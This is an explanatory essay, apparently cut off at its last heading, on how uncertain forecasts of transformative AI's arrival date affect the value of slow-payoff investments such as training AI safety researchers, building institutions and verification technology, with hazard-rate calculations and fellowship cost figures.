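# Slow-payoff investments that grow in value if transformative AI arrives late

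## Slow investments and the disputed date of transformative AI

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world on a civilisational scale, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress. Nobody knows when it will arrive. Some ways of preparing for it help within weeks, but others are slow-payoff investments, which yield most of their benefit five or more years after the work starts.

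Some AI safety work produces results within weeks, while other work takes years. If an AI company plans to release a model next month, a team can test it for dangerous behaviour before then, and the company can fix the model or hold it back based on the results. A university that opens a doctoral programme in AI safety has to recruit its first students, see them through their theses and wait until they lead their own research. Governments also choose between fast and slow investments. An official can write a policy memo in a week, and a minister can act on it the next. A new agency needs a law, a budget and staff, and the staff need some years of casework before they know the industry well enough to regulate it.

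Slow investments in this field fall into four broad kinds, which are training researchers, building institutions, developing verification technology, and enhancing human intelligence. The institutions include regulators with technical staff and standing scientific panels. Verification means checking that another party keeps to an agreement without having to trust its word. The main route to enhancing intelligence is through the genes of future children, who then need about two decades to grow up. All four kinds lose much of their value if transformative AI arrives before they pay off, so anyone deciding whether to fund them needs a view about when it will arrive.

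### What forecasters are forecasting

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord places the threshold for transformative AI at the point where the world changes dramatically. His examples are AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned (pursuing goals its makers did not intend), AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. Ord chose this point because people mostly want their plans to produce results before it, since later events are likely to disrupt whatever is still unfinished.

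Other forecasters use terms such as artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence, and each defines them a little differently. Two people who name different years may therefore have different events in mind.

A timeline is a belief about when transformative AI will arrive, and a probability for each year expresses it far better than a single date. Ord reports a forecast that shows why, from Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid progress, and has a reputation for expecting AI early. Kokotajlo forecast when AI would be at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely single year was 2028, yet Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median, the year by which arrival is as likely as not, was 2030, and 10% of the probability lay more than about 25 years away. Ord also divided the forecast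 by American presidential terms, and 24% of it fell after January 2037, when the second term after the present one ends.

Ord's own distribution is lopsided in the same way but wider. Its median is 2038, and its 80% interval, which excludes the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, runs from 3 to 100 years. He gives about a 20% chance of transformative AI within five years. He takes both early arrival (by about 2030) and late arrival (the 2040s or after) seriously, and puts somewhat under half of his probability on late arrival.

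Ord thinks experts disagree because the evidence cannot settle the date. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in early 2025 that AI amounting to a country of geniuses in a data centre would almost certainly arrive no later than 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, had a median estimate of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Both camps have responded to evidence. Over five years, the average forecast for AGI on the prediction site Metaculus fell from about 50 years away to about 5. Since 2023 Erdil has moved his forecast earlier, while Kokotajlo had moved his later by the time Ord wrote. Ord concludes that an outsider who cannot tell which expert has better judgment should spread belief across the whole range of dates. His argument does not settle how far strong new evidence should shift that spread, and a good deal of such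 evidence arrived in the autumn of 2026.

### The evidence of late 2026

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tracks progress by time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. If that pace continued, horizons would grow tenfold each year and reach some 270 hours, nearly seven working weeks, by late 2027.

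The trend itself looks solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the calculation with the uncertainty in the human completion times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. The individual horizons were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times as large as the normal spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

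Leaders of AI companies expect this progress to reach their own laboratories soon. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, collected their statements in a 2026 report on automated AI R&D, the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produce better AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI has set March 2028 as the goal for a "true automated researcher". Amodei said in January 2026 that the current generation of AI might be only one to two years from building the next on its own. These statements suggest full automation of AI R&D at around 2028. That would not yet be transformative AI, but it could bring it much closer, since each generation of systems could speed up work on the next.

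Some of that acceleration has already begun at Anthropic, which METR's researchers examined from inside. Mowshowitz (2026) summarised their findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI). Capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI probably accounted for most of the increase. Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible readings.

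Even so, METR's assessment moved forecasts a long way. Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project regularly revise theirs. In April 2026, the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would keep using for software engineering even if the alternative were to lay off all its human software engineers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he gave even odds that a superhuman AI researcher, which a company would prefer to the best human research team in the world, would exist before 2029. After METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from it in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of that pace for November. All of them now expect the superhuman researcher in 2027, and they put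 the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Kokotajlo's earlier forecast for the white-collar milestone, which Ord had quoted, gave a 27% chance by his peak year of 2028, whereas the new estimates are near even odds a year sooner.

Other forecasters moved in the same direction, but not as far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives slightly less than even odds of the superhuman researcher arriving in 2027 and warns against treating superintelligence that year as the baseline. He also reports that the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months.

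The main reason for doubt is that AI is improving on work where a computer can check the answer, such as coding and mathematics, because developers can train models on it by trial and error. This training is much harder where success is ill-defined or slow to show, as in choosing a research direction. METR's November tests included some of this harder work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models asked to design new evaluations produced none that METR's staff considered useful, and that the models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

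Company data on everyday use support the same conclusion. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark with figures OpenAI and Google released about real work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if horizons double every 3.6 months, real work would trail the benchmark by only a year and a half. The date depends far more on the rate of growth than on this gap. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon lengthened much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If horizons on real work doubled only once a year, the same five doublings would take five years, and harder milestones would be delayed much longer. A few months of data from one company are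 not enough to establish which rate will hold.

### A panel that expects 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives much later dates. The institute surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events. The median expert named 2050, and the middle half of the experts' forecast ran from 2039 to 2065. The median superforecaster named 2047.

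These years assume that the event happens before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. Without that assumption, the panel's answers imply roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and a 40% chance by 2050.

The milestone is demanding and differs from Ord's. A commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the occupation's economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. More than half of the panel must also agree that such a system exists. A single occupation that falls short is enough to delay the date, even if AI has already automated its own research or doubled the pace of science. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same panel about AI's effect on society, the experts gave on average a 35% chance that by 2040 it would at least match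 agriculture's. That question is closer to Ord's definition of transformative AI, and the experts' answer to it was considerably earlier.

The survey also predates the autumn's evidence, since it ran from 20 April to 11 May. The median expert expected that at the end of 2026 the best model on METR's benchmark would manage tasks of 3.4 hours at an 80% success rate. Before the survey closed, a model from Anthropic had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. The panel may have underrated the speed of progress on software and still be right that the last occupations will take decades. Its figures are reasonable grounds for still considering the 2040s, though weaker grounds than the median of 2050 alone suggests.

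### Two routes to late arrival

Transformative AI could arrive late because progress slows. IFP lists several ways this could happen even if companies automate their research. Limited computing power may restrict how many experiments they can run, each further improvement may take more effort than the last, data may run short, and skill at checkable tasks may not carry over to messy ones. Full automation might then only keep progress at its present rate. Epoch AI's benchmarking showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026, although Anthropic's did. Shocks from outside the laboratories could also slow progress. Ord mentions the bursting of a financial bubble and a Chinese invasion of Taiwan that cuts off the West's largest source of chips.

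Governments could also delay transformative AI on purpose. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the former head of Google DeepMind, have all publicly suggested they would support managing the pace. New York has taken the cruder step of pausing permits for the largest new data centres, and fourteen American states are considering moratoria.

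Most of this would not push arrival into the 2040s. The pacing that IFP proposes might still allow much faster progress than today's. One country also could not delay arrival alone for long, since IFP puts the American lead at only about eight months and expects dangerous capabilities to spread as training becomes cheaper. A fifteen-year delay would need an agreement that includes China and a way to enforce it.

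Many of the best-known forecasts leave out deliberate delay. The AI Futures Project's forecasters did not settle this point among themselves until August, when the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) stated that their dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The November dates depend on a similar condition. Estimating the overall chance of late arrival therefore requires adding the chance of deliberate delay. Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster gives a 10% chance of arrival after 2040 if nobody intervenes, and a 20% chance that governments hold AI back until then. The overall chance of late arrival is 20% plus a tenth of the remaining 80%, or 28%.

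News of rapid progress can also push the two parts of that sum in opposite directions, because it makes a natural slowdown less likely and gives governments more reason to step in. Lifland and colleagues responded to their own shortened forecast by calling for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

A slow investment can gain value whether AI progress slows on its own or governments deliberately delay it. If progress slows on its own, students graduate and agencies gain experience in the extra years, and nobody has to act to preserve that time. A deliberate delay would last only as long as governments maintained it, and they could abandon it at short notice. AI development might then resume quickly, so a twenty-year project would be less certain to get the time it needs. But verification technology and regulators with technical knowledge would be useful during the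 delay itself, because governments would need both to keep it in force.

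## How the arrival date changes what a slow investment is worth

Because the arrival date is uncertain, a slow investment's worth today is its expected value, which is the average of its worth under each possible arrival date, weighted by that date's probability.

Let m be the maturity time, the number of years from starting an investment to its first real use. For each later year t, the calculation needs three quantities. P(t) is the probability that transformative AI arrives in year t. V(t) is the payoff, meaning what the investment has produced by then, such as a number of trained researchers or a working inspection device. L(t) is the leverage, meaning how much good a given effort does if AI arrives in that year, apart from how likely the year is. The expected value is the sum of their products:

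Expected value = Σ P(t) × V(t) × L(t), over all years t later than m

Arrival dates before m add nothing to this sum. This slightly understates the investment's value, since a half-built regulator may still be of some use, and people will make some important decisions about AI after it arrives. But unfinished work would probably lose most of its value, and counting it as zero keeps the arithmetic simple.

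### The chance of finishing in time

The calculation is simplest if one ignores leverage and assumes the same payoff whenever AI arrives after the maturity time of m years. The expected value is then the payoff multiplied by the chance that AI has not arrived within m years. That chance depends on the hazard rate, which is the chance that transformative AI arrives in the coming year, given that it has not arrived yet. If the hazard rate is a constant h, the chance of no arrival within m years is (1 − h)^m. At a 10% hazard rate, for example, the chance of no arrival within three years is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%.

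| Years from the start | Chance AI has not arrived, 10% hazard rate | Chance AI has not arrived, 5% hazard rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 86% |
| 10 | 35% | 60% |
| 20 | 12% | 36% |
| 30 | 4% | 21% |

A 10% hazard rate corresponds to a median arrival date in 2033, and a 5% rate to one in 2040.

At a 10% annual hazard rate, a project that matures in three years has a 73% chance of doing so before transformative AI arrives, and one that matures in 20 years has a 12% chance. A funder choosing between them would therefore need the 20-year project to have about 6 times the payoff to break even. At a 5% hazard rate, it would need only 2.4 times the payoff. A ten-year project needs 2.1 times the three-year payoff at the higher rate and 1.4 times at the lower, while a 30-year project needs 17 times and 4 times. Halving the hazard rate therefore matters much more for a 30-year project than for a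 ten-year one.

These ratios depend only on what happens after year 3. If AI arrives in 2028, the three-year project and the 20-year project both fail, so a high chance of arrival in the next two years lowers the value of both in the same proportion. Suppose a forecaster gives even odds of arrival within three years and a 3% hazard rate in every year after that. The 20-year project then has only a 30% chance of maturing in time. To be worth as much as the alternatives, it needs 3.4 times the payoff of work that pays off within weeks, but only 1.7 times the payoff of the three-year project. Forecasts of arrival in 2027 or 2028 are thus a strong reason to do more work that pays off at once, but a much weaker reason to prefer three-year projects to 20-year ones, unless the forecaster also expects the hazard rate to stay high through the 2030s.

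### If AI arrives in 2045

Now suppose AI arrives at the start of 2045, 18 years after a project begins in January 2027. Three-year and ten-year projects both finish in time, so the ten-year project is the better choice if its payoff is any larger. A 20-year project matures in January 2047, two years too late. It would have been ready in time if it had started in 2024, and it would be ready with three years to spare if AI arrived in 2050.

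Finishing early still has some advantage if a project does good in every year of use. The three-year project would be in use for 15 years before 2045 and the ten-year project for eight, so the ten-year project would have to do nearly twice as much good each year to match the three-year project's total.

How long fast work stays useful can also matter as much as when AI arrives. A method for testing the AI models of 2027 may be obsolete by 2045. Suppose the three-year project helps only if AI arrives within ten years, while the 20-year project keeps its value indefinitely. At a 5% hazard rate, AI has a 26% chance of arriving between year 3 and year 10, and a 36% chance of arriving after year 20. The 20-year project is then worth more even if the two payoffs are equal. At a 10% hazard rate, the chances are 38% and 12%, so the 20-year project needs about 3 times the payoff of the three-year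 project to match it, instead of the 6 times it would need if the fast work never became obsolete.

All of the value of a 20-year project lies in scenarios where transformative AI arrives late, so a planner who considers only arrival in 2030 will judge every such project worthless. Funders can't count on AI arriving as late as 2045, so they have to estimate how much a project would help in the late scenarios and multiply that by the probability of those scenarios.

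### Why a constant hazard rate is a simplification

In real forecasts, the hazard rate changes over time. Ord's works out at about 3.5% a year for the first three years, then about 6% a year until his median of 2038, and less than 2% a year afterwards. On this forecast, a three-year project has a 90% chance of maturing before transformative AI arrives and a 20-year project has roughly a 40% chance, so the 20-year project needs a little over twice the payoff to be worth as much.

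The main reason to expect a rise and then a fall is that AI progress depends on inputs that cannot keep growing as fast as they are now. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that investment and the research workforce will probably hit bottlenecks around 2030, so either AGI arrives by about then or progress slows markedly. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how large such a slowdown could be, using a model in which time horizons grow in proportion to computing power. Given OpenAI's projection of its own computing power, the model predicts that AI systems will complete month-long tasks at 80% reliability seven years later than a simple extension of the trend suggests. The model assumes that AI cannot speed up its own development through better software alone. If the acceleration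 that METR found at Anthropic continues, the delay would be shorter.

The hazard rate can also fall because forecasters learn from the years in which nothing happens. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains a method that Tom Davidson used in 2021 to forecast AGI from very little information. Davidson treated each year as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success. In the simplest version, which uses a rule devised by Pierre-Simon Laplace, the estimated chance of success after N failures in a row is 1/(N + 2), so each failure lowers the estimate. AI research began in about 1956, so by 2021 there had been 65 years without success, and the estimate for the next year was 1 in 67, or 1.5%.

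Davidson's results also depended on what he counted as a trial. His central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4% if each calendar year was a trial, and 15% if each 1% increase in the computing power behind the largest AI system was a trial. The second estimate was higher because computing power was growing so quickly. Both forecasts are now out of date, since the method ignored how close AI had come to the goal. But AGI is still more likely to arrive in a year when computing power grows rapidly than in a year when it grows slowly.

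Uncertainty about the hazard rate itself makes slow investments more valuable. Suppose a forecaster thinks the rate is equally likely to be 10% or 2% a year. The average is 6%, and at a constant 6% a 20-year project would have a 29% chance of maturing in time. But the forecaster should give it a 39% chance, the average of 12% (the chance at a 10% rate) and 67% (the chance at a 2% rate). If AI has still not arrived after 20 years, the 2% rate is probably the right one, and the forecaster's estimate falls to about 3%. Using a single average rate therefore undervalues long projects, and the error grows with the maturity time.

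If governments agreed to hold AI back, the hazard rate would be close to zero while they enforced the agreement, and it could jump well above its earlier level if the agreement collapsed.

### A book that takes five years

Ord applied this reasoning to his own work in his essay for Forethought. After publishing *The Precipice*, his book on risks to humanity's survival, he thought transformative AI was too close to leave time for another. A book takes about five years to have real impact, including the time to plan it, find a publisher, write it, wait for publication and reach readers. He puts the chance of AI arriving before then at 1 in 5, so a new book would keep 80% of the value it would have if AI were not coming. He now thinks he gave too much weight to the argument against writing one.

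The loss is small because Ord gives AI a low chance of arriving within five years. At an annual hazard rate of 5%, the book would lose 23% of its value, and at 10% it would lose 41%. A forecaster who expects AI in 2027 or 2028 would discount the book's value much more. The calculation also counts the book's full value if AI arrives in year 6, when most of its eventual readers would not yet have read it.

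A loss of 20% or even 40% often does not change the decision, because a person's best option is frequently several times better than their second best. Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be the best about half the time after they account for when transformative AI might arrive. He adds that fewer people work on AI safety and governance now than will later, which raises the value of direct work done now. He thinks this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late.

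### What it is worth to finish sooner

The same probabilities can show how much speeding up a project is worth. In *FAQ: Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on reprogenetics (choosing or changing the genes of future children), makes this calculation for a plan that would save the world from AI. He considers an effort that brings the rescue forward from year 50 to year 40. The effort makes a difference only if AI arrives between those years, so its value is the probability of that happening.

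At a 5% hazard rate, the chance that AI has not arrived is 12.9% after 40 years and 7.7% after 50, a difference of about 5 percentage points of risk. At a 10% hazard rate, the chances are 1.5% and 0.5%, a difference of about 1 point. Benson-Tilsen argues that even 1 point is a great deal when the risk is human extinction. He adds that if humanity has only one long-term way out of this risk, reaching it a year sooner is worth as much as extending a pause in AI development by a year.

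His earlier essay, *The benefit of intervening sooner* (2022), sets out a fuller model of a plan to enhance human intelligence and then have the enhanced people work out how to make AI safe. It assumes that nothing useful happens for the first 20 years after the method exists, while the children grow up, and that the research then goes through ten consecutive stages averaging two years each. The whole plan therefore takes about 40 years once the method is ready. At a 5% hazard rate, having the method ready in 5 years instead of 10 lowers the risk by 2.3 percentage points, and having it in 10 years instead of 15 lowers it by 1.8 points. At a 3% hazard rate, having it in 10 years instead of 15 lowers the risk by 3.1 points.

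Both calculations assume that AI would certainly destroy humanity without the plan, that the plan certainly works once complete, and that the plan doesn't affect when AI arrives. Benson-Tilsen calls these simplifications and says readers should scale the results down. If the chance of catastrophe without the plan is 20%, and the plan has a 50% chance of working, the 5-point gain from completing it in year 40 instead of year 50 shrinks to half a point. He also concedes that completing such a plan five or ten years sooner may not be feasible.

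Speeding up a project by ten years raises its chance of finishing before AI arrives much more if the project was already due to mature sooner. Cutting the maturity time from 20 years to 10 raises that chance by 24 percentage points at a 5% hazard rate, and by 23 points at 10%. A funder who can speed up either a 20-year project or a 50-year one by ten years would therefore need a strong reason to choose the 50-year one.

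### Leverage

The calculations so far assume that a given effort is equally useful whenever AI arrives, which is doubtful. If AI arrives soon, few people will have worked on the problem, so each may matter more. If it arrives late, the field will have had longer to grow and learn what works, but governments and companies may have already done much of the work.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by William MacAskill and Mia Taylor, compares leverage in three scenarios, in which companies fully automate AI R&D by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 scenario, an American company probably does this first, in a world much like today's, and progress afterwards is very fast. By 2035, China may be in the lead, and societies will have had a decade to get used to AI. By 2045, the United States and China are about equally likely to lead,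 and progress after automation is probably slower.

MacAskill and Taylor divide useful work into two kinds. The first lowers the chance that AI takes over from humanity. Its value is the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover, so lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth more in a scenario where humanity would go on to do well. The second improves how the future goes if there is no takeover, for example by preventing a small group from using AI to seize power. Its value is the improvement multiplied by the chance that no takeover happens.

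To compare how good the future would be in each scenario if AI does not take over, the two authors each estimated the chance of a nearly ideal future. They calculated it from four probabilities, each of which assumes that humanity has avoided the failures in the rows above it.

| | Taylor: 2027, 2035, 2045 | MacAskill: 2027, 2035, 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| No group of fewer than 20 people controls nearly all resources | 76%, 80%, 75% | 80.1%, 86.5%, 80.1% |
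| No other global catastrophe | 97%, 96%, 95% | 98.5%, 97%, 95.5% |
| Enough people in power have good enough values | 57%, 65%, 55% | 16%, 19.5%, 13.7% |
| No failure of moral reflection or of bargaining between value systems | 50%, 55%, 40% | 34.5%, 41.6%, 40.1% |
| Value of the future, as printed | 0.21, 0.27, 0.14 | 0.044, 0.068, 0.043 |

Taylor rates the future three to five times as highly as MacAskill does, mostly because they disagree about how often people in power will have good enough values, but they agree much more closely on how the arrival dates compare. On Taylor's figures, a future in which transformative AI arrives in 2035 is worth 1.3 times as much as one in which it arrives in 2027, and 1.9 times as much as one in which it arrives in 2045. On MacAskill's figures, the ratios are 1.5 and 1.6. Taylor's 1.9 appears to be a mistake, since her four probabilities for 2045 multiply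 to 0.157 instead of 0.14, which would make the ratio about 1.75. The 2027 scenario scores lower than 2035 mainly because a sudden leap in AI makes an extreme concentration of power more likely, and the 2045 scenario mainly because authoritarian governments, above all China's, would have more influence.

From these figures, MacAskill and Taylor conclude that work against AI takeover probably has the most leverage if AI arrives in two to ten years. People who can start direct work now should focus on the early end of that range, because they may reduce risk by 30 to 50% more if AI arrives in 2027 than if it arrives in 2035. Funders should focus on the late end, because new projects need time before they can use large sums well. Work to improve a future without takeover probably has the most leverage if AI arrives after more than ten years, since humanity is then more likely to avoid takeover.

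The authors have little confidence in the numbers. They call several of them illegible guesses and say they could easily have ranked the 2027 scenario highest on a different day. They had expected late arrival to come out best, but changed their minds when they considered China's growing influence. They want readers to keep the method, which is to multiply a reduction in risk by the value of the future it protects.

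*Timelines to what?*, published in June 2026 by a staff member of the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving under the name tlevin, gives early arrival far more weight. It multiplies the value of work by 3 for the period before 2029, by 1 for 2029 to 2036, and by 1/3 after 2036. It takes its reasons from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who argues that early scenarios are more neglected and easier to prepare for. The multipliers are median answers to a somewhat different question in an internal survey from 2024, and tlevin says they may be totally wrong.

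The essay applies the multipliers to the years in which people will make the most important decisions about AI, which may fall before or after any particular system arrives. Greenblatt put 15% of the importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. The multipliers change these shares to 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%. The essay considers a master's degree that takes up 2027 and 2028 and makes the student 40% more effective until 2036. Without the multipliers, the degree is slightly better than starting work at once, at 63 to 60 on Greenblatt's shares up to 2036. With them, it is worse, at 61 to 87, because the student spends the most valuable years in class.

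Applying the same multipliers to arrival dates changes the break-even figures for slow investments. The table shows the payoff that a 20-year project starting in January 2027 would need to break even with a faster one, as a multiple of the faster project's payoff.

| Faster alternative | Hazard rate | Without leverage | With multipliers of 3, 1 and 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-year project | 10% | 6.0 | 12 |
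| Three-year project | 5% | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| Work that pays off at once | 10% | 8.2 | 28 |
| Work that pays off at once | 5% | 2.8 | 6.7 |

The multiplier of 3 doesn't raise the value of the three-year project, which is not ready before the end of 2029. The 20-year project still becomes less valuable relative to it, because all of the 20-year project's value comes after 2036, when the multiplier is 1/3. Work that pays off at once does gain from the multiplier of 3, so compared with that work, the 20-year project's required payoff rises to 28 times at a 10% hazard rate, which few projects could offer. At a 5% rate, a 20-year project needs 3.8 times the payoff of a three-year one and could still be a reasonable choice.

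MacAskill and Taylor's estimates have a milder effect. If removing a percentage point of takeover risk is worth about 0.6 times as much after 2036 as before, and the same effort removes as much risk at either time, the 20-year project needs 8 times the three-year project's payoff at a 10% hazard rate and 2.9 times at 5%. For work that improves a future without takeover, leverage may be higher if AI arrives late. If it were twice as high after 2036, the required payoffs would fall to 4.4 and 2.0 times. They wouldn't fall further because a three-year project that keeps its value also benefits from the higher leverage.

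Whether preparing for early or late arrival has more leverage depends partly on how dangerous AI is. Oscar Delaney's *What timelines to act on* (2026) notes that someone who thinks the overall risk is low will expect most catastrophes to follow an unusually early arrival, and so will want to prepare for that. Someone who thinks the risk is very high may expect humanity to survive only if AI arrives late, and will want to make the most of the extra time. Delaney finds the case for focusing on early arrival a little stronger and suggests planning around the 30th percentile of one's forecast, the date by which AI has a 30% chance of arriving. On Ord's forecast that would be about 2033. Taken literally, this rule would exclude every project that takes ten years, although Delaney acknowledges that in theory one should weigh all dates by their probability.

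### Growth early, direct work late

The arrival date also affects the order in which a field should do its work. Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, asked when an hour of work does the most good. Direct work on a danger is usually more useful close to the event, because people know less about it further ahead. A researcher who spent the 2010s making one kind of AI safe might have chosen the wrong kind, or solved a problem that AI companies would have solved anyway. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

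Other work is better done early. Changing a field's direction, which Ord calls course-setting, helps more the sooner it happens, because less effort goes into the wrong thing. Training is useful for longer if it comes early in a career. Growth can compound because new recruits bring in others, and Ord suggested that one early hour of building a movement might produce a hundred hours of work later. He therefore recommended putting more early effort into growth and course-setting, and leaving more of the direct work until the danger was near.

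The advice assumed a distant arrival date. Ord cited expert surveys with median dates of 2040 and 2050 for human-level AI, which left 25 to 35 years. With less time, growth has fewer years to compound. If a field's resources grow at a rate g and the hazard rate is h, waiting a year multiplies the resources by 1 + g but leaves only a 1 − h chance of using them before AI arrives. Ignoring leverage, waiting is worthwhile if (1 + g) × (1 − h) is greater than 1. MacAskill and Taylor report that the effective altruism community, which has worked on AI risk for many years, has grown by 10 to 25% a year. Growth of 25% justifies waiting at any hazard rate below 20%, while growth of 10% does so only below about 9%.

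*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* presents an older model of spending on AI safety that supports similar advice for money. Donors in the model choose each decade how much to spend on research and how much to invest for later. If the median arrival date is 2050, the best plan is to spend at most about 3% of the money a year. If the median is only ten years away, the best plan is to spend 5% a year in the first decade and 1–2% afterwards. In a later comment, the model's author adapted it to people's time, assuming that effort spent on recruiting and training earns a 20% return. Under that assumption and a median of 2050, the best plan is for everyone to recruit and train until 2050, then put about 30% of their time into research.

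Nobody should follow that schedule literally, because the model assumes that donors can turn money into research instantly and at any scale, which ignores the time investments take to mature. A field that did no research until 2050 would also struggle to recruit. Ord wrote in 2014 that some early research is necessary to win academic credibility and keep a movement going. A reader of his essay added that interesting research is better than talk at attracting people who want to do research.

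Ord gave another reason to begin direct work early, which he called serial depth. Some work has stages that must be done in order, like the floors of a skyscraper, so extra workers cannot make up for a late start. He was less certain of this reason than of any other, because the business examples he knew involved delays of only a couple of years. The delay in Benson-Tilsen's plan is far longer, since the children need 20 years to grow up before the first stage of research can begin.

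## Training AI safety researchers

AI safety researchers study how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Some do technical work on the systems, and others work on policy and governance. Training them is partly a slow investment. A student can produce useful research within three or four years of becoming interested, but usually needs about ten years to lead a team and train others.

### From a first course to leading a team

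Suppose an undergraduate becomes interested in AI safety in January 2027, halfway through her second year. She takes an introductory course alongside her degree and graduates in mid-2029. That summer she joins MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), a research fellowship in Berkeley and London that pairs fellows with established researchers for 12 weeks. Fellows can apply for a funded extension of six to 12 months. She then spends five years on a doctorate and two more on her first independent research. In mid-2037 she starts to lead a team and mentor newcomers.

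The table shows the chance that transformative AI has not arrived by the time she reaches each stage, at constant hazard rates of 10% and 5%.

| Stage | Date | Chance AI has not arrived, 10% hazard rate | Chance AI has not arrived, 5% hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes her degree | mid-2029 | 77% | 88% |
| Finishes the fellowship and its extension | mid-2030 | 69% | 84% |
| Finishes her doctorate | mid-2035 | 41% | 65% |
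| Leads a team | mid-2037 | 33% | 58% |

A safety researcher's training can be valuable before it is complete. MATS fellows have co-authored more than 150 papers, many presumably within a year or two of entering the field. A funder who expects transformative AI in the early 2030s can therefore still get some value from the early stages of training.

The doctorate is harder to justify on such a forecast. Without it, she could join a research organisation in mid-2030 and perhaps lead a team three years later. Her chance of leading one before AI arrives would rise from 33% to 50% at the higher hazard rate, and from 58% to 72% at the lower. To make up for the delay, the doctorate would have to make her 1.5 times as useful a leader at the higher rate, and 1.2 times at the lower. Even if AI arrives as late as the start of 2045, she leads for seven and a half years with the doctorate and eleven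 and a half without it, so it must make her about 1.5 times as useful in each of those years. The research she does as a doctoral student lowers all these thresholds.

Funders can also shorten training by recruiting people who already have some of the necessary skills. A postdoctoral researcher in mathematics who joins a fellowship in 2027 could be doing independent safety research in 2028.

### What a fellowship costs and where its alumni go

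Fellowships are small, and an intensive one costs tens of thousands of dollars per person. According to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, MATS had trained 446 fellows in four years with more than 100 mentors. Each fellow receives a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, plus housing, meals, travel and a research manager. For a cohort of 120, stipends and computing alone cost $3.2 million.

MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni now work directly in AI safety or security and around 10% have co-founded AI safety startups. At that rate, stipends and computing cost about $34,000 per alumnus now in the field. *Field Building Analysis*, an online compilation of estimates, puts the cost of a career change at $5,000 to $40,000, with MATS among the more expensive programmes. Housing and staff probably bring the MATS figure above $40,000. The compilation also reports that 37% of a 2022 cohort at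 BlueDot, which runs introductory courses, work full-time in AI safety.

These percentages are weak evidence of how many people a programme adds to the field, because some alumni would have entered it anyway. MATS's alumni survey of late 2025 cannot settle the question. It drew 123 replies, and *Where do MATS alumni go?* cautions that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer. In an earlier survey, *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, 10% of alumni credited the programme with bringing a publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% by one to six months. Comparing applicants who narrowly won a place with those who narrowly missed one would give a better estimate of the fellowship's effect.

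### How compounding works over 4 and 19 years

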